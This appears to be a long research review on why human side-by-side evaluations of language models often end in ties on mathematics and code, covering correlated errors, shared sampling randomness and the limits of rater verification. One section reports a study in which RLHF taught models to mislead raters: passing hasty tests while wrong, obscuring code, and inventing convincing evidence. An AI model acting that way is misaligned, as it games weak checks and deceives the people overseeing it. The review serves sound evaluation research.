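Some public datasets contain no ties because their creators removed them. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, collected 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites from real users and released 6,390 of them as Arena Webdev Preferences. They removed every tie, as well as pairs whose code differed by less than 5% of its characters, pairs in which a website failed to build, and votes from users who spent less than a minute on the websites. Each of the other filters probably also excluded comparisons that were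 likely to end in a tie.

This cleaning makes sense for a dataset that tests whether an AI judge can predict a human choice. But because every remaining vote favours one website, the dataset can't be used to estimate how often people have a preference between two websites. Even on these votes, the most accurate judge that Chi and colleagues tested predicted the user's choice only 70.2% of the time, so many of the preferences may have been slight or depended on personal taste.

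Other datasets keep the ties but record them in different ways. The rankings in *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people play two AI-built games and vote, count both "tie" and "both bad" as half a win for each side and discard skipped comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* charts the distribution of its raters' verdicts in each subject, but its written explanations are more informative here. Raters used words related to correctness in 62.4% of their explanations for science and mathematics and 55.1% of those for code, more than in the other subjects. They evidently regarded correctness as important in these subjects, although mentioning it doesn't prove that they checked it.

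### What holds across the studies

| Evaluation | Who judged | What counted as a tie | Overall tie rate | Tie rate for mathematics, code or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM, SFT against RLHF | Two raters per prompt | No clear advantage for either answer | 55% | 70% mathematics, 72% programming, 64% logic |
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | "Tie", probably with "both are bad" | 30–40% | About 29–46% for mathematics (estimate) |
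| Nemotron-4 340B against GPT-4 | Trained raters | Same score for both answers | 47% | Chart only, with no separate mathematics category |
| *UltraFeedback* | Majority of three people | No winner | Not given | 26% for coding, mathematics and logic together |
| Llama 3 against three rivals | Raters using a seven-point scale | "About the same", probably also "slightly better" | Excluded | Excluded |
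| Qwen against GPT-3.5 | Three raters per prompt | Not defined | Chart only | Not separated |

Both website visitors and trained raters decline to pick a winner in a large share of comparisons. Overall tie rates from different evaluations can't be compared directly because they depend heavily on the models, the scale and the wording of the options.

There is less evidence that ties are more common on mathematics and programming. ChatGLM's raters tied about 1.4 times as often on reasoning subjects as on others, and arena voters tied about 1.35 times as often on the least subjective prompts. These ratios are similar despite coming from different raters, languages and models, so a real effect of this size is plausible. It would raise a typical arena tie rate of 35% to just under 50%. Something else in the ChatGLM evaluation would have to contribute for the rate to reach 70%, and the two obvious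 candidates are the close relationship between the models and the lenient tie rule.

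## Do the answers tie because both models are equally good at the task?

If the two models are equally capable, raters may have called ties because neither answer was better. To test this explanation, suppose that raters could check every answer perfectly and cared only about correctness. They would pick a winner when exactly one answer was right and call every other pair a tie. They would often reach a 70% tie rate, sometimes even when one model was much more capable than the other.

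### How often perfect raters would tie

Let pA be the share of questions that model A answers correctly, and pB the share for model B. If A's success on a question is independent of B's, both models are right with probability pA·pB, and both are wrong with probability (1 − pA)(1 − pB).

Real models tend to succeed on the same questions. The covariance, C, is the share of questions that both get right minus the share that independent models would both get right. It raises the share that both get wrong by the same amount. If A's overall accuracy stays the same but more of its successes fall on questions that B also solves, then fewer fall on questions that B fails, and the two models fail together more often. The covariance therefore counts twice:

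P(tie) = pA·pB + (1 − pA)(1 − pB) + 2C

If two models each answer 60% of questions correctly and their results are independent, both are right on 36% and both are wrong on 16%, so perfect raters tie on 52%. If the covariance between their correctness, C, is 0.09, both are right on 45% and both are wrong on 25%, so the tie rate rises to 70% even though each model still answers 60% correctly.

If two models have the same accuracy p, their correlation is C divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 if the models are independent and 1 if they always succeed and fail together. In the example it is 0.09 / 0.24, or 0.375.

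| Accuracy of both models | Ties if the models are independent | Correlation needed for 70% ties |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.375 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.06 |
| 82% | 70% | 0 |
| 90% | 82% | Already above 70% |
| 98% | 96% | Already above 70% |

Tie rates are symmetric around 50% accuracy, so two independent models tie on 70% of questions when each is right 18% of the time, just as they do when each is right 82% of the time. The same tie rate can therefore occur because the prompts are too easy, because they are too hard, or because they are moderately difficult and the models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones.

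A test set that mixes easy and hard problems can produce this correlation, and ChatGLM's tie rate, even if the models' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and each model solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. If the models succeed or fail independently on each prompt, they tie on 82% of the easy prompts and 58% of the hard ones, or 70% overall.

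Two models can tie on 70% of questions and still differ widely in accuracy. Suppose one is right on 80% of questions and the other on 50%, and the stronger model solves everything the weaker one does. Perfect raters would then call 70% of the comparisons ties and prefer the stronger model in the other 30%. The evidence about relative ability is in the decisive comparisons, because with perfect raters the difference between the models' win rates would equal the difference in their accuracy. In ChatGLM's results, the difference in win rates was 2 points in mathematics and 16 points in programming, even though programming had a slightly higher tie rate. However, much of the advice that the programming prompts asked for can't be marked simply right or wrong.

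Jung and colleagues checked the answers behind a set of mathematics votes on Chatbot Arena. Both answers were correct in 67% of the pairs and both were wrong in 10%, so raters who judged only correctness, and judged it perfectly, would have tied on 77%. The actual voters tied on between 29% and 46%. By this standard, ChatGLM's 70% tie rate is unremarkable for mathematics, while the arena rate is low and needs explaining. Arena voters often choose between two correct answers on style, which ChatGLM's lenient tie rule probably discouraged.

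### Shared mistakes in related models

An SFT model and its RLHF version can be expected to fail on the same questions more often than most pairs of models, because the RLHF model starts as a copy and the drift penalty keeps it close to the original. Hou and colleagues kept their model closer still by also training it on a small amount of human-written answers during the reinforcement learning. They did this because, after RLHF, the model sometimes described itself as "an AI assistant" instead of ChatGLM and produced invalid JSON, a data format that other programs need to read.

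They also dropped training prompts on which the model's own answers all received nearly the same reward, since the model could learn little from them. If the reward model was poor at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, this filter may have removed many mathematics prompts and left the model's mathematical ability largely unchanged. The paper does not report how many prompts they removed in each subject, so this is only a possibility.

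Nobody has published the overlap between the two ChatGLM models' mistakes, but there is evidence from other models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, this happened 42% of the time, against 13% for random guessing among the wrong options. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, it happened 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing.

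Pairs of models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs. So did pairs of highly accurate models, even from different companies. One pair, a Llama model that can interpret images and the text-only model it appears to build on, chose the same wrong option 97% of the time.

These figures can't go straight into the tie formula, because they describe which mistakes two models make, not how often they fail together. They still matter for real raters. When two answers to an equation end in different numbers, at least one must be wrong, so the rater has a reason to look for the error. The rater doesn't get that clue when both answers end in the same wrong number.

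Unrelated models also make some of the same errors. On a test of Colombian law, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), though at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) reports signs of shared errors between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on graduate-level science questions, but its 46 questions are too few for a firm conclusion.

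### How shared randomness adds ties

Luck also affects whether two models tie. A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely ones, so two identical copies may answer the same question differently, one correctly and one not. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, removed this source of difference by making the models use the same random numbers. Two models that assign nearly the same probabilities to the next word will then usually pick the same word, so their answers stay similar.

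The team tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, three compressed versions of it and two smaller Llama models. The models answered 500 questions from arena users, ten times each, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. Shared randomness raised the number of ties between the least compressed version and the original model by 24%, and between the least compressed version and the other two compressed versions by 11% and 15%. These are relative increases, and the effect could be larger or smaller with human raters than with GPT-4o. The team expects shared randomness to matter for fine-tuned versions of one base model too, which would include an SFT model and its RLHF version, but its main tests used compressed models and models of different sizes.

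A simplified case in the paper shows that the tie rate can change greatly while the models' ability stays the same. Suppose a question has two possible one-word answers, and model A gives the better one 80% of the time and model B 75%. With separate random numbers, A wins 20% of comparisons, B wins 15%, and 65% are ties. With shared random numbers, A wins 5%, B never wins, and 95% are ties, so A still leads by 5 points.

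Ties of this kind help an evaluator because they replace comparisons that luck would have decided. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to compare very similar models on a standard test when the models shared randomness. Similarly, detecting a 2-point lead in ChatGLM's mathematics would take about 9,400 prompts at a tie rate of 52%, but 5,900 at 70%.

### ChatGLM's scores on an automatic test

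Hou and colleagues also ran the models on AlignBench, which has 683 Chinese questions in eight categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 using a reference answer and marking criteria. The table shows these scores beside the RLHF model's lead in the human evaluation. AlignBench has no programming category, and the human evaluation has no category that matches AlignBench's open questions.

| Category | SFT model | RLHF model | Change | Lead with human raters (points) |
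|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.87 | 5.85 | −0.02 | 2 |
| Logic | 5.42 | 6.02 | +0.60 | 4 |
| Writing | 7.45 | 7.92 | +0.47 | 32 |
| Role-play | 7.38 | 7.96 | +0.58 | 26 |
| Open questions | 7.13 | 8.18 | +1.05 | No matching category |

The mathematics scores support the explanation that both models are equally good at the task. Neither a judge with reference answers nor the human raters found a difference between them. The AlignBench questions were hard enough to show an improvement, since GPT-4 scored 7.56 on them and a later version scored 7.80. The human evaluation used a different set of 50 mathematics prompts, which may have been easier.

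In logic, the RLHF model's score rose by more than in writing or role-play, yet human raters gave it only 10 wins to 8, while giving it a clear lead in the other two. The raters may have missed an improvement in reasoning that a judge with reference answers could see. The rise could also be due to chance. AlignBench has about 85 questions per category on average, so one answer that improves from the lowest mark to the highest raises a category's score by about 0.1, and six such answers would account for the whole rise in logic.

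Four of the five preference-trained models in the same table improved in mathematics, which weakens the idea that preference training can't help with it. The 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM model went from 2.71 to 3.57 with PPO and to 3.41 with DPO. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 0.25 with DPO, reaching 6.12, and DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model rose from 5.71 to 6.13 with DPO. Only the PPO version of the 32-billion-parameter model failed to improve, and that is the version the human raters saw. A comparison with the DPO version might have given the RLHF side a slightly larger lead in mathematics.

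GPT-4 makes mistakes when judging mathematics, even with a reference answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* describes a small test in which GPT-4 compared two models' answers to 10 mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders. It accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 trials without help, in 6 when it first worked through the problem, and in 3 when it had a reference solution. The flat mathematics score is good evidence against a large gain, but it does not rule out a small one.

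### A mathematics gain in Nemotron-4

Nemotron-4 340B improved at mathematics during preference training, although nearly half of the comparisons in its human evaluation were ties. NVIDIA tested it after each stage on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with known answers. It scored 87.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 88.5% after DPO. Three rounds of a related method, which also accounts for how much better one answer is than the other, raised the score to 91.1%, 91.8% and 92.3%.

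The model's error rate therefore fell by more than a third, from 12.1% to 7.7%. Even perfect raters comparing the SFT model with the final model on GSM8K would record ties on 82% of the problems if the two models were independent, and on up to 96% if the final model solved everything the SFT model did. On 50 problems, the final model would lead by about two wins. ChatGLM's RLHF model led by one, so ChatGLM's human evaluation would probably have missed a gain as large as Nemotron's.

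According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, NVIDIA checked the models' answers to problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets against the known solutions instead of asking raters to choose the better answer. It marked correct answers as preferred and incorrect ones as rejected, and trained on these labels with the same method it used for human preferences. Because the signal for these problems was a verifiable reward, it would be a mistake to conclude that human preference taught Nemotron mathematics.

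Most other pairs, including those from prompts with no objective answer, got their labels from an AI judge or from a reward model trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples. NVIDIA doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of label, so human ratings may have helped as well. The result still shows that a fine-tuned model can have room to improve at mathematics, and that training on pairs with reliable labels can produce the improvement.

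The evidence for programming is less clear. Nemotron's HumanEval score rose from 66.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 73.2% at the end. NVIDIA describes no automatic check for the programming pairs, so the reward model may have driven this gain. But the score fell and rose between rounds, and part of the gain was recovery, since the score had reached 70.7% before the general fine-tuning stage lowered it.

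GSM8K is also a flawed test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that judged 42% of GSM8K's questions invalid. Nemotron matched the published answers to more than 92% of the questions, so it must have matched the answers to many invalid questions too. NVIDIA also trained on problems from the same source as the test, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of mathematics.

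### When both models fail

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* attributes the similar win rates of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in mathematics and coding to both models failing hard questions. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, GPT-4's average win rate against the other models was 66.1% in mathematics and 56.3% in coding, compared with 63.8% and 55.0% for GPT-3.5. In science and engineering knowledge, GPT-4's rate was 76.6% and GPT-3.5's was 52.8%.

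The average also included much weaker opponents. LLaMA-13B won only 7.5% of its mathematics comparisons and 2.1% of its coding ones, so GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could both beat it often without being equally good. When two models are compared directly, questions that both fail add ties, but questions that only one gets right can still show which model is stronger. This may be why GPT-4 remained clearly ahead of GPT-3.5 in their direct comparison.

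MT-Bench has only ten questions per subject, so a few hard ones can change the result considerably. Errors in the answer key can too. NVIDIA later found that 13 of the benchmark's 30 reference answers in reasoning, mathematics and coding were incorrect, so a judge relying on them could mark a correct answer as wrong.

The ChatGLM models' middling AlignBench score suggests that some of their mathematics ties came from both models answering correctly and others from both answering incorrectly. A mathematician could settle the question in a day or two at most by marking the 100 answers to the 50 mathematics prompts, but only the developers have those answers.

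### Stronger models and harder prompts

By 2026, the strongest models solve nearly every mathematics problem that a rater without specialist training could write. Under the formula, two independent models that are each right 98% of the time would tie on 96% of problems if raters judged only correctness. If one of the models were right 99% of the time instead, they would tie on about 97%, even though the other would make twice as many mistakes.

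Votes on Chatbot Arena are consistent with a shift from both models failing towards both succeeding. In *What Do Models Still Suck At*, a talk on the arena's data, Gostev (2026) counted "both are bad" votes in comparisons between the 25 strongest models. They made up 17–20% of votes before reasoning models arrived and about 9% in the most recent period. In mathematics, the share fell substantially from an initial 25–27%. On programming prompts from expert users, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

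A "both are bad" vote may be about style, so these figures only approximate the share of pairs in which both answers were wrong. Gostev also notes that users now ask harder questions, which can raise the share even as models improve. The decline would probably have been steeper on a fixed set of questions.

Differences between models that are hard to see on easy prompts can become clear on harder ones. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) compares Claude models with and without extended thinking, which gives a model more time to reason. This is a useful parallel to the ChatGLM evaluation because the two versions are otherwise almost identical. Users preferred the thinking versions on difficult prompts, but there was little difference on easier ones. Most of the prompts were no harder than undergraduate level and only 4% were reasoning tasks, so the thinking versions gained no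 overall advantage in the ranking. Human judges clearly noticed a much larger improvement in reasoning, such as o1-preview's over GPT-4o, on challenging prompts.

Harder prompts reduce ties only up to a point. If two models are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the formula gives a tie rate of 96% at 98% accuracy, 68% at 80% and 50% at 50%. On still harder prompts, the rate rises again because both models fail more often, reaching 68% at 20% accuracy. Real votes do not clearly show this second rise. Tang and colleagues found extra ties on the easiest arena prompts but no significant increase on the hardest. This may be because voters who can't tell that both answers are wrong still pick the more convincing one.

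An evaluator who wants the fewest ties should therefore choose problems that the models solve about half the time. For the strongest models of 2026, those problems are well beyond what most raters could solve, and checking the answers may take far longer than the few minutes raters usually get for a side-by-side comparison.

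## Can raters tell which answer is correct?

In some split pairs, where one answer is correct and the other is wrong, raters can't tell which is right. Some raters will call these ties, and others will confidently pick the answer that looks better. The ties raise the tie rate, but the results don't show whether a rater picked an answer for its looks or its correctness.

### What checking a solution takes

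Suppose a question asks for every solution to x² = 3x, and a model divides both sides by x and answers x = 3. A rater who puts 3 back into the equation gets 9 on both sides, so the answer seems right. But x = 0 is also a solution, which the model lost when it divided by x. To find the mistake, the rater has to solve the equation again or follow the working closely enough to spot the bad step, which in a long problem means redoing the derivation.

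Running a program can mislead a rater in the same way. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) discusses a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats, and an assertion, a line of code meant to check the function's result. The assertion works on both examples in the function's documentation. But for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it requires the result [1, 1] and rejects the correct one, [1]. A programmer who tries only the documented examples won't see the fault, because the first list in each has no repeated number.

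Finding the input that exposes a bug, or the wrong step in a solution, takes time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing the code in each answer. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and consult manuals. University-level proofs need specialists. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests how well AI judges grade such proofs, used 48 experts, who graded answers only in the fields in which they publish. They spent more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 21 hours each. Raters in an ordinary side-by-side evaluation usually have a few minutes per pair.

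### When the check fails

In a hypothetical evaluation with 100 mathematics prompts, the two models are both right or both wrong on 60, and raters call these ties. Only one model is right on each of the other 40, the RLHF model on 22 and the SFT model on 18, so the RLHF model is 4 percentage points more accurate. Raters can identify the correct answer in half of the pairs on each side, which gives the RLHF model 11 wins and the SFT model 9. The final result depends on how they judge the remaining 20 pairs.

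| What raters do | RLHF model wins | Ties | SFT model wins | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the correct answer in every split pair | 22 | 60 | 18 | 4 |
| Call the 20 unresolved pairs ties | 11 | 80 | 9 | 2 |
| Pick the longer RLHF answer in 70% of the 20 pairs | 25 | 60 | 15 | 10 |

If raters call the unresolved pairs ties, the RLHF model's lead shrinks to 2 points. It still wins 55% of the decisive comparisons, as it would with perfect raters, but only 20 comparisons are decisive instead of 40. The developers would need twice as many prompts to detect the improvement.

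If raters choose by appearance instead, the lead grows to 10 points. The tie rate is then 60%, the same as with perfect raters, so we can't use it to detect the problem.

The general formula is

measured lead = k × T + (1 − k) × S × (2q − 1)

where T is the true lead, S is the number of split pairs, k is the share of split pairs that raters resolve, and q is the share of their guesses that go to the RLHF model. In the example this is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 40 × 0.4, or 2 + 8. Only the 2 comes from mathematical ability, and the 8 comes from a taste for longer answers. If the SFT model had been right in 22 split pairs and the RLHF model in 18, the same raters would have put the RLHF model 6 points ahead, even though it was 4 points worse.

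The example also treats the 60 pairs without a correctness difference as if they always end in ties. In practice, Arena voters often pick a winner between two correct answers, so style can add to the measured lead in these pairs too.

In ChatGLM's mathematics results, raters picked a winner on 30% of the prompts and declared ties on the other 70%. Two equally accurate models with unrelated errors produce split pairs, in which only one answer is correct, on at most 50% of prompts, and related models usually produce fewer. If raters picked a winner only when they recognised the correct answer, they must have resolved at least 60% of the split pairs. On these assumptions, raters' failure to recognise the correct answer explains at most 20 of the 70 percentage points of ties. The limit is looser if raters picked some winners for clarity or layout, as they probably did.

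In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a model write two long factual answers to each prompt, then inserted factual errors into one of them. Three non-expert raters judged every pair. They called ties in 18% of cases and, when they chose, picked the answer without the inserted errors 76.8% of the time. Overall, roughly 63% of judgements were right, 19% were wrong and 18% were ties, so raters missed the better answer about as often by calling a tie as by choosing the worse one.

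These were factual answers, and the balance might be different for mathematics. Some of the picks counted as mistakes may also be defensible, because the answer without inserted errors could contain errors of its own.

### How RLHF can make errors harder to see

So far, we have assumed that raters spot errors equally well in both models' answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF can change how well raters spot errors. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding model on reference solutions to problems from APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, and then trained it further with PPO. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

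The team hired 20 students, mainly in computer science and electronic engineering, gave each of them 10 practice programs, and dropped those who cheated or were careless. The remaining 10 judged programs for 250 sampled questions. A rater saw one problem and one program, without knowing which model had written it, and had 10 minutes to decide whether the program was correct. Raters could write their own tests and run the program. They rated their confidence that the program was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and the team counted ratings above 50% as approval. Raters earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $1 for a wrong one.

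The share of programs that raters approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after RLHF, but the share that were correct barely rose. The raters' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong programs they accepted, rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on problems that the models before and after RLHF both got wrong, so the increase isn't due to the two models failing on different problems.

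Carelessness is unlikely to explain the rise in raters' errors. Raters spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for nine of the ten raters, but with so few people the increase is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The training reward explains much of the result. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they simulated a human check. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the simulated check gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. Passing every test correlated at only 0.49 with the verdicts.

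The RLHF model learned to pass the kind of tests people write in a hurry. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater tried, while the SFT model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The RLHF programs were also harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. On one problem, both models wrote faulty programs. The SFT model's program was clearly laid out, and a rater saw from reading it that it missed a condition. The RLHF model's program passed fewer of the benchmark's tests (32.6%, against 58.1%), but it was hard to follow, so the rater relied on three tests, all of which it passed.

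Because the reward was simulated, this experiment doesn't show that a reward model trained on real programming comparisons would have the same effect. In a second experiment, the team used a reward model built from real Chatbot Arena votes to train a model to answer questions about long passages. The 35 raters had three minutes per answer. Their approval rose by 9.4 points, again with almost no gain in correctness, and their false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. After RLHF, the model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

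In a further experiment, the team rewarded the coding model only when its program passed every test. The programs became more correct, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the simulated check. The larger rise therefore probably came from rewarding any program that satisfied a weak check, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Wen and colleagues asked raters to judge single programs, not pairs, so the effect on ties has to be inferred. Suppose both models write a wrong program for the same problem, and a rater judges each one independently with the false positive rates above. The rater would accept only the RLHF program in 34% of cases, accept only the SFT program in 15%, and rate the two as tied in the remaining 51%. Perfect raters would tie on all of these pairs, but these errors would give the RLHF model an 18-point lead.

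Seeing the programs side by side could help raters, because if two programs give different results for an input with one correct output, at least one is wrong. It could also tempt raters to stop checking once one program looks neater. The experiment also used small models. Larger ones make fewer errors on such problems, though their remaining errors may be harder to find.

### How much does expertise help?

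Professional experience doesn't guarantee reliable checking. Kaufman and colleagues asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for 26 short functions. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. They rated their confidence at roughly 4 out of 5 in both cases. In a follow-up study, 10 developers described their reasoning aloud. They often compared the assertion with the documentation phrase by phrase, which can miss logic errors when the wording matches.

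Experts who take their time do better than ordinary voters. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students fact-check Chatbot Arena answers as experts. The original voters agreed with an expert in 73–83% of cases, and two experts agreed with each other in 79–90%. The team attributes most of the difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

The visitors' mistakes also made the stronger model look less dominant. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of its comparisons with Llama 2 13B according to visitors, but 87% and 89% according to the two experts. These samples cover all subjects, and the study has no separate figures for mathematics or code.

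The closest figure for mathematics comes from Jung and colleagues, who found that arena voters chose the correct answer in 74% of split pairs. Some of those choices must have been lucky guesses. If the other 26% of votes all went to the wrong answer, and voters guessed evenly when they couldn't tell, they recognised the correct answer in only about 48% of split pairs and guessed it in another 26%. The worked example's assumption that raters recognise the correct answer in half of split pairs is therefore reasonable for arena voters, although the questions they voted on were probably easier than average.

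Former mathematics competitors are much more reliable. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 AI-written proofs for *The Open Proof Corpus*. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it. They marked proofs correct or incorrect, with a reference solution where one existed, and could decline any they found too complex.

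Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. The true rate may be higher, since two judges can miss the same subtle error and agree. Most disagreements arose because one judge had missed an error, which clearer instructions couldn't have prevented.

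If judges with a 5% error rate had graded each answer separately and picked a winner only when the grades differed, they would have recorded about 23 wins, 58 ties and 19 losses in the worked example. This is close to the true 22, 60 and 18.

Checking only the final answer would have missed many of the flaws. On problems with a known final answer, accuracy fell by 8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and by almost 30% for OpenAI's o3 when the proof also had to be correct. A rater who sees that o3 got the right number could easily approve a flawed proof. Two solutions with the right number would look like a fair tie, even if only one proof was sound.

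Agreement is lower on more advanced material. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of AI models on graph theory, two experts graded graduate-level proofs. Their Cohen's kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for complete agreement) was 0.57 on one set of answers and 0.52 on another, which counts as moderate. The olympiad judges' 90.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.80, if the proofs that two judges graded were correct as often as the rest. Different marking schemes may explain part of the gap, but 84% of the olympiad judges' problems were at high-school level, where errors are easier to settle.

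Researchers who need dependable grades for hard proofs often use several graders. *QEDBENCH* assigned two experts to each problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements. Its graders also had to justify their grades in writing and mark where each error occurred.

### Can critiques and tools help raters?

A rater who can't find an error may still recognise it when someone points it out. McAleese and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

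CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write a critique both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. OpenAI had made the test harder for critics by asking contractors to insert only bugs that a critic missed at least once in three tries. On errors that models had made naturally, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues think the unaided reviewers did badly mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they lacked knowledge of particular Python libraries.

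The critics also reported nonexistent bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent problems than the model did by itself. In a side-by-side comparison, a critique that points out a real bug could lead a rater to choose the better answer instead of calling a tie, but a report of a nonexistent bug could lead a rater to reject one of two equally good answers.

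The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person who reviewed the answer with the critique found a serious flaw in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Most of these answers weren't code, so the result suggests that critiques can help in other subjects too.

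OpenAI did not test whether a model trained on critique-assisted ratings writes better code. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, but warned that critics could introduce consistent biases that RLHF might reinforce. Their programs were also short, whereas bugs in larger projects can span many files.

Later experiments confirm that people find it hard to use AI advice selectively. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked factual claims with different kinds of AI help. Raters who saw the AI's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on claims the AI had misjudged. When the AI was right, raters who saw its verdict and reasoning were only about 86% accurate, so they also rejected some good advice. Search results alone made no difference, possibly because raters ignored them.

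Explanations helped more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used reasoning questions from the LSAT, an American law-school admission test. The AI alone answered 60% correctly. People who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, while those who also read its explanation scored 72.5%. The second group still corrected only 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers.

The quality of an explanation also matters. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, comments that described an assertion in plain English did not help programmers overall. Programmers were less accurate with poor comments than with good ones, and their average confidence was higher with poor comments (4.25) than with no comment (3.99).

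Other tools let a judge test an answer directly. Findeis and colleagues gave AI judges a web search tool and the ability to run code, then measured how often they chose the correct answer from a pair. For hard programming, they built 310 pairs from APPS, each with a correct reference program and a faulty one written by GPT-4. One of the strongest judges, built on GPT-4o, chose the correct program in 38% of pairs, worse than guessing. The judges seem to have favoured the style of the GPT-4 programs. When the GPT-4o judge could run the code, its accuracy rose to 72%.

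The same approach worked much less well in mathematics. The team took 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and paired each wrong answer with the reference solution. Judges that used code to check the arithmetic were right about 56% of the time, and one judge without tools did better than all of them. Running code checks the calculation, but not whether the solution set up the right one. Problems that a strong model fails may also be more likely to have faulty reference answers, which would lower any judge's score.

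Running code lowered the best judges' accuracy by up to 9% on simple functions, where they were already right more than 97% of the time. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the code-running system added errors.

Wen's hurried raters were too willing to accept wrong programs, whereas the AI judges tested for *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) often rejected correct ones, and more elaborate prompts could make this worse. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that AI judges systematically underrated the correctness of code written by people and tended to overrate code written by models. This bias matters less when both answers come from versions of the same model.

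The best AI judges now come close to expert graders on proofs. In tests by Dekoninck and colleagues, GPT-5 judged 90.8% of proofs correctly, about as well as the human judges. The team had given the human judges summaries of possible gaps, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which was told not to give a verdict. The judges said the summaries made them faster and more accurate. To check whether the judges had started to copy the AI, the team compared their verdicts with o4-mini's own before and after introducing the summaries, and found no significant difference in agreement.

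An AI judge grades proofs much less accurately without a reference solution and marking scheme. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested a judge built on o3 with and without these materials. Without them, it scored weak proofs, which human graders had given 0 to 2 on a seven-point scale, an average of 1.7 points too high. Such a judge could mistake two failed proofs for reasonable attempts, or miss the gap between a failed proof and a partly successful one. Even with the marking scheme, the judge sometimes treated fatal logical errors as minor omissions.

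*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes similar weaknesses in an automatic grader that otherwise agreed well with experts on 840 olympiad-style solutions. The grader sometimes caught details that human graders might overlook, but it missed some high-level logical errors and gave low marks to correct solutions that used unusual methods. Its developers recommend using it alongside human graders.

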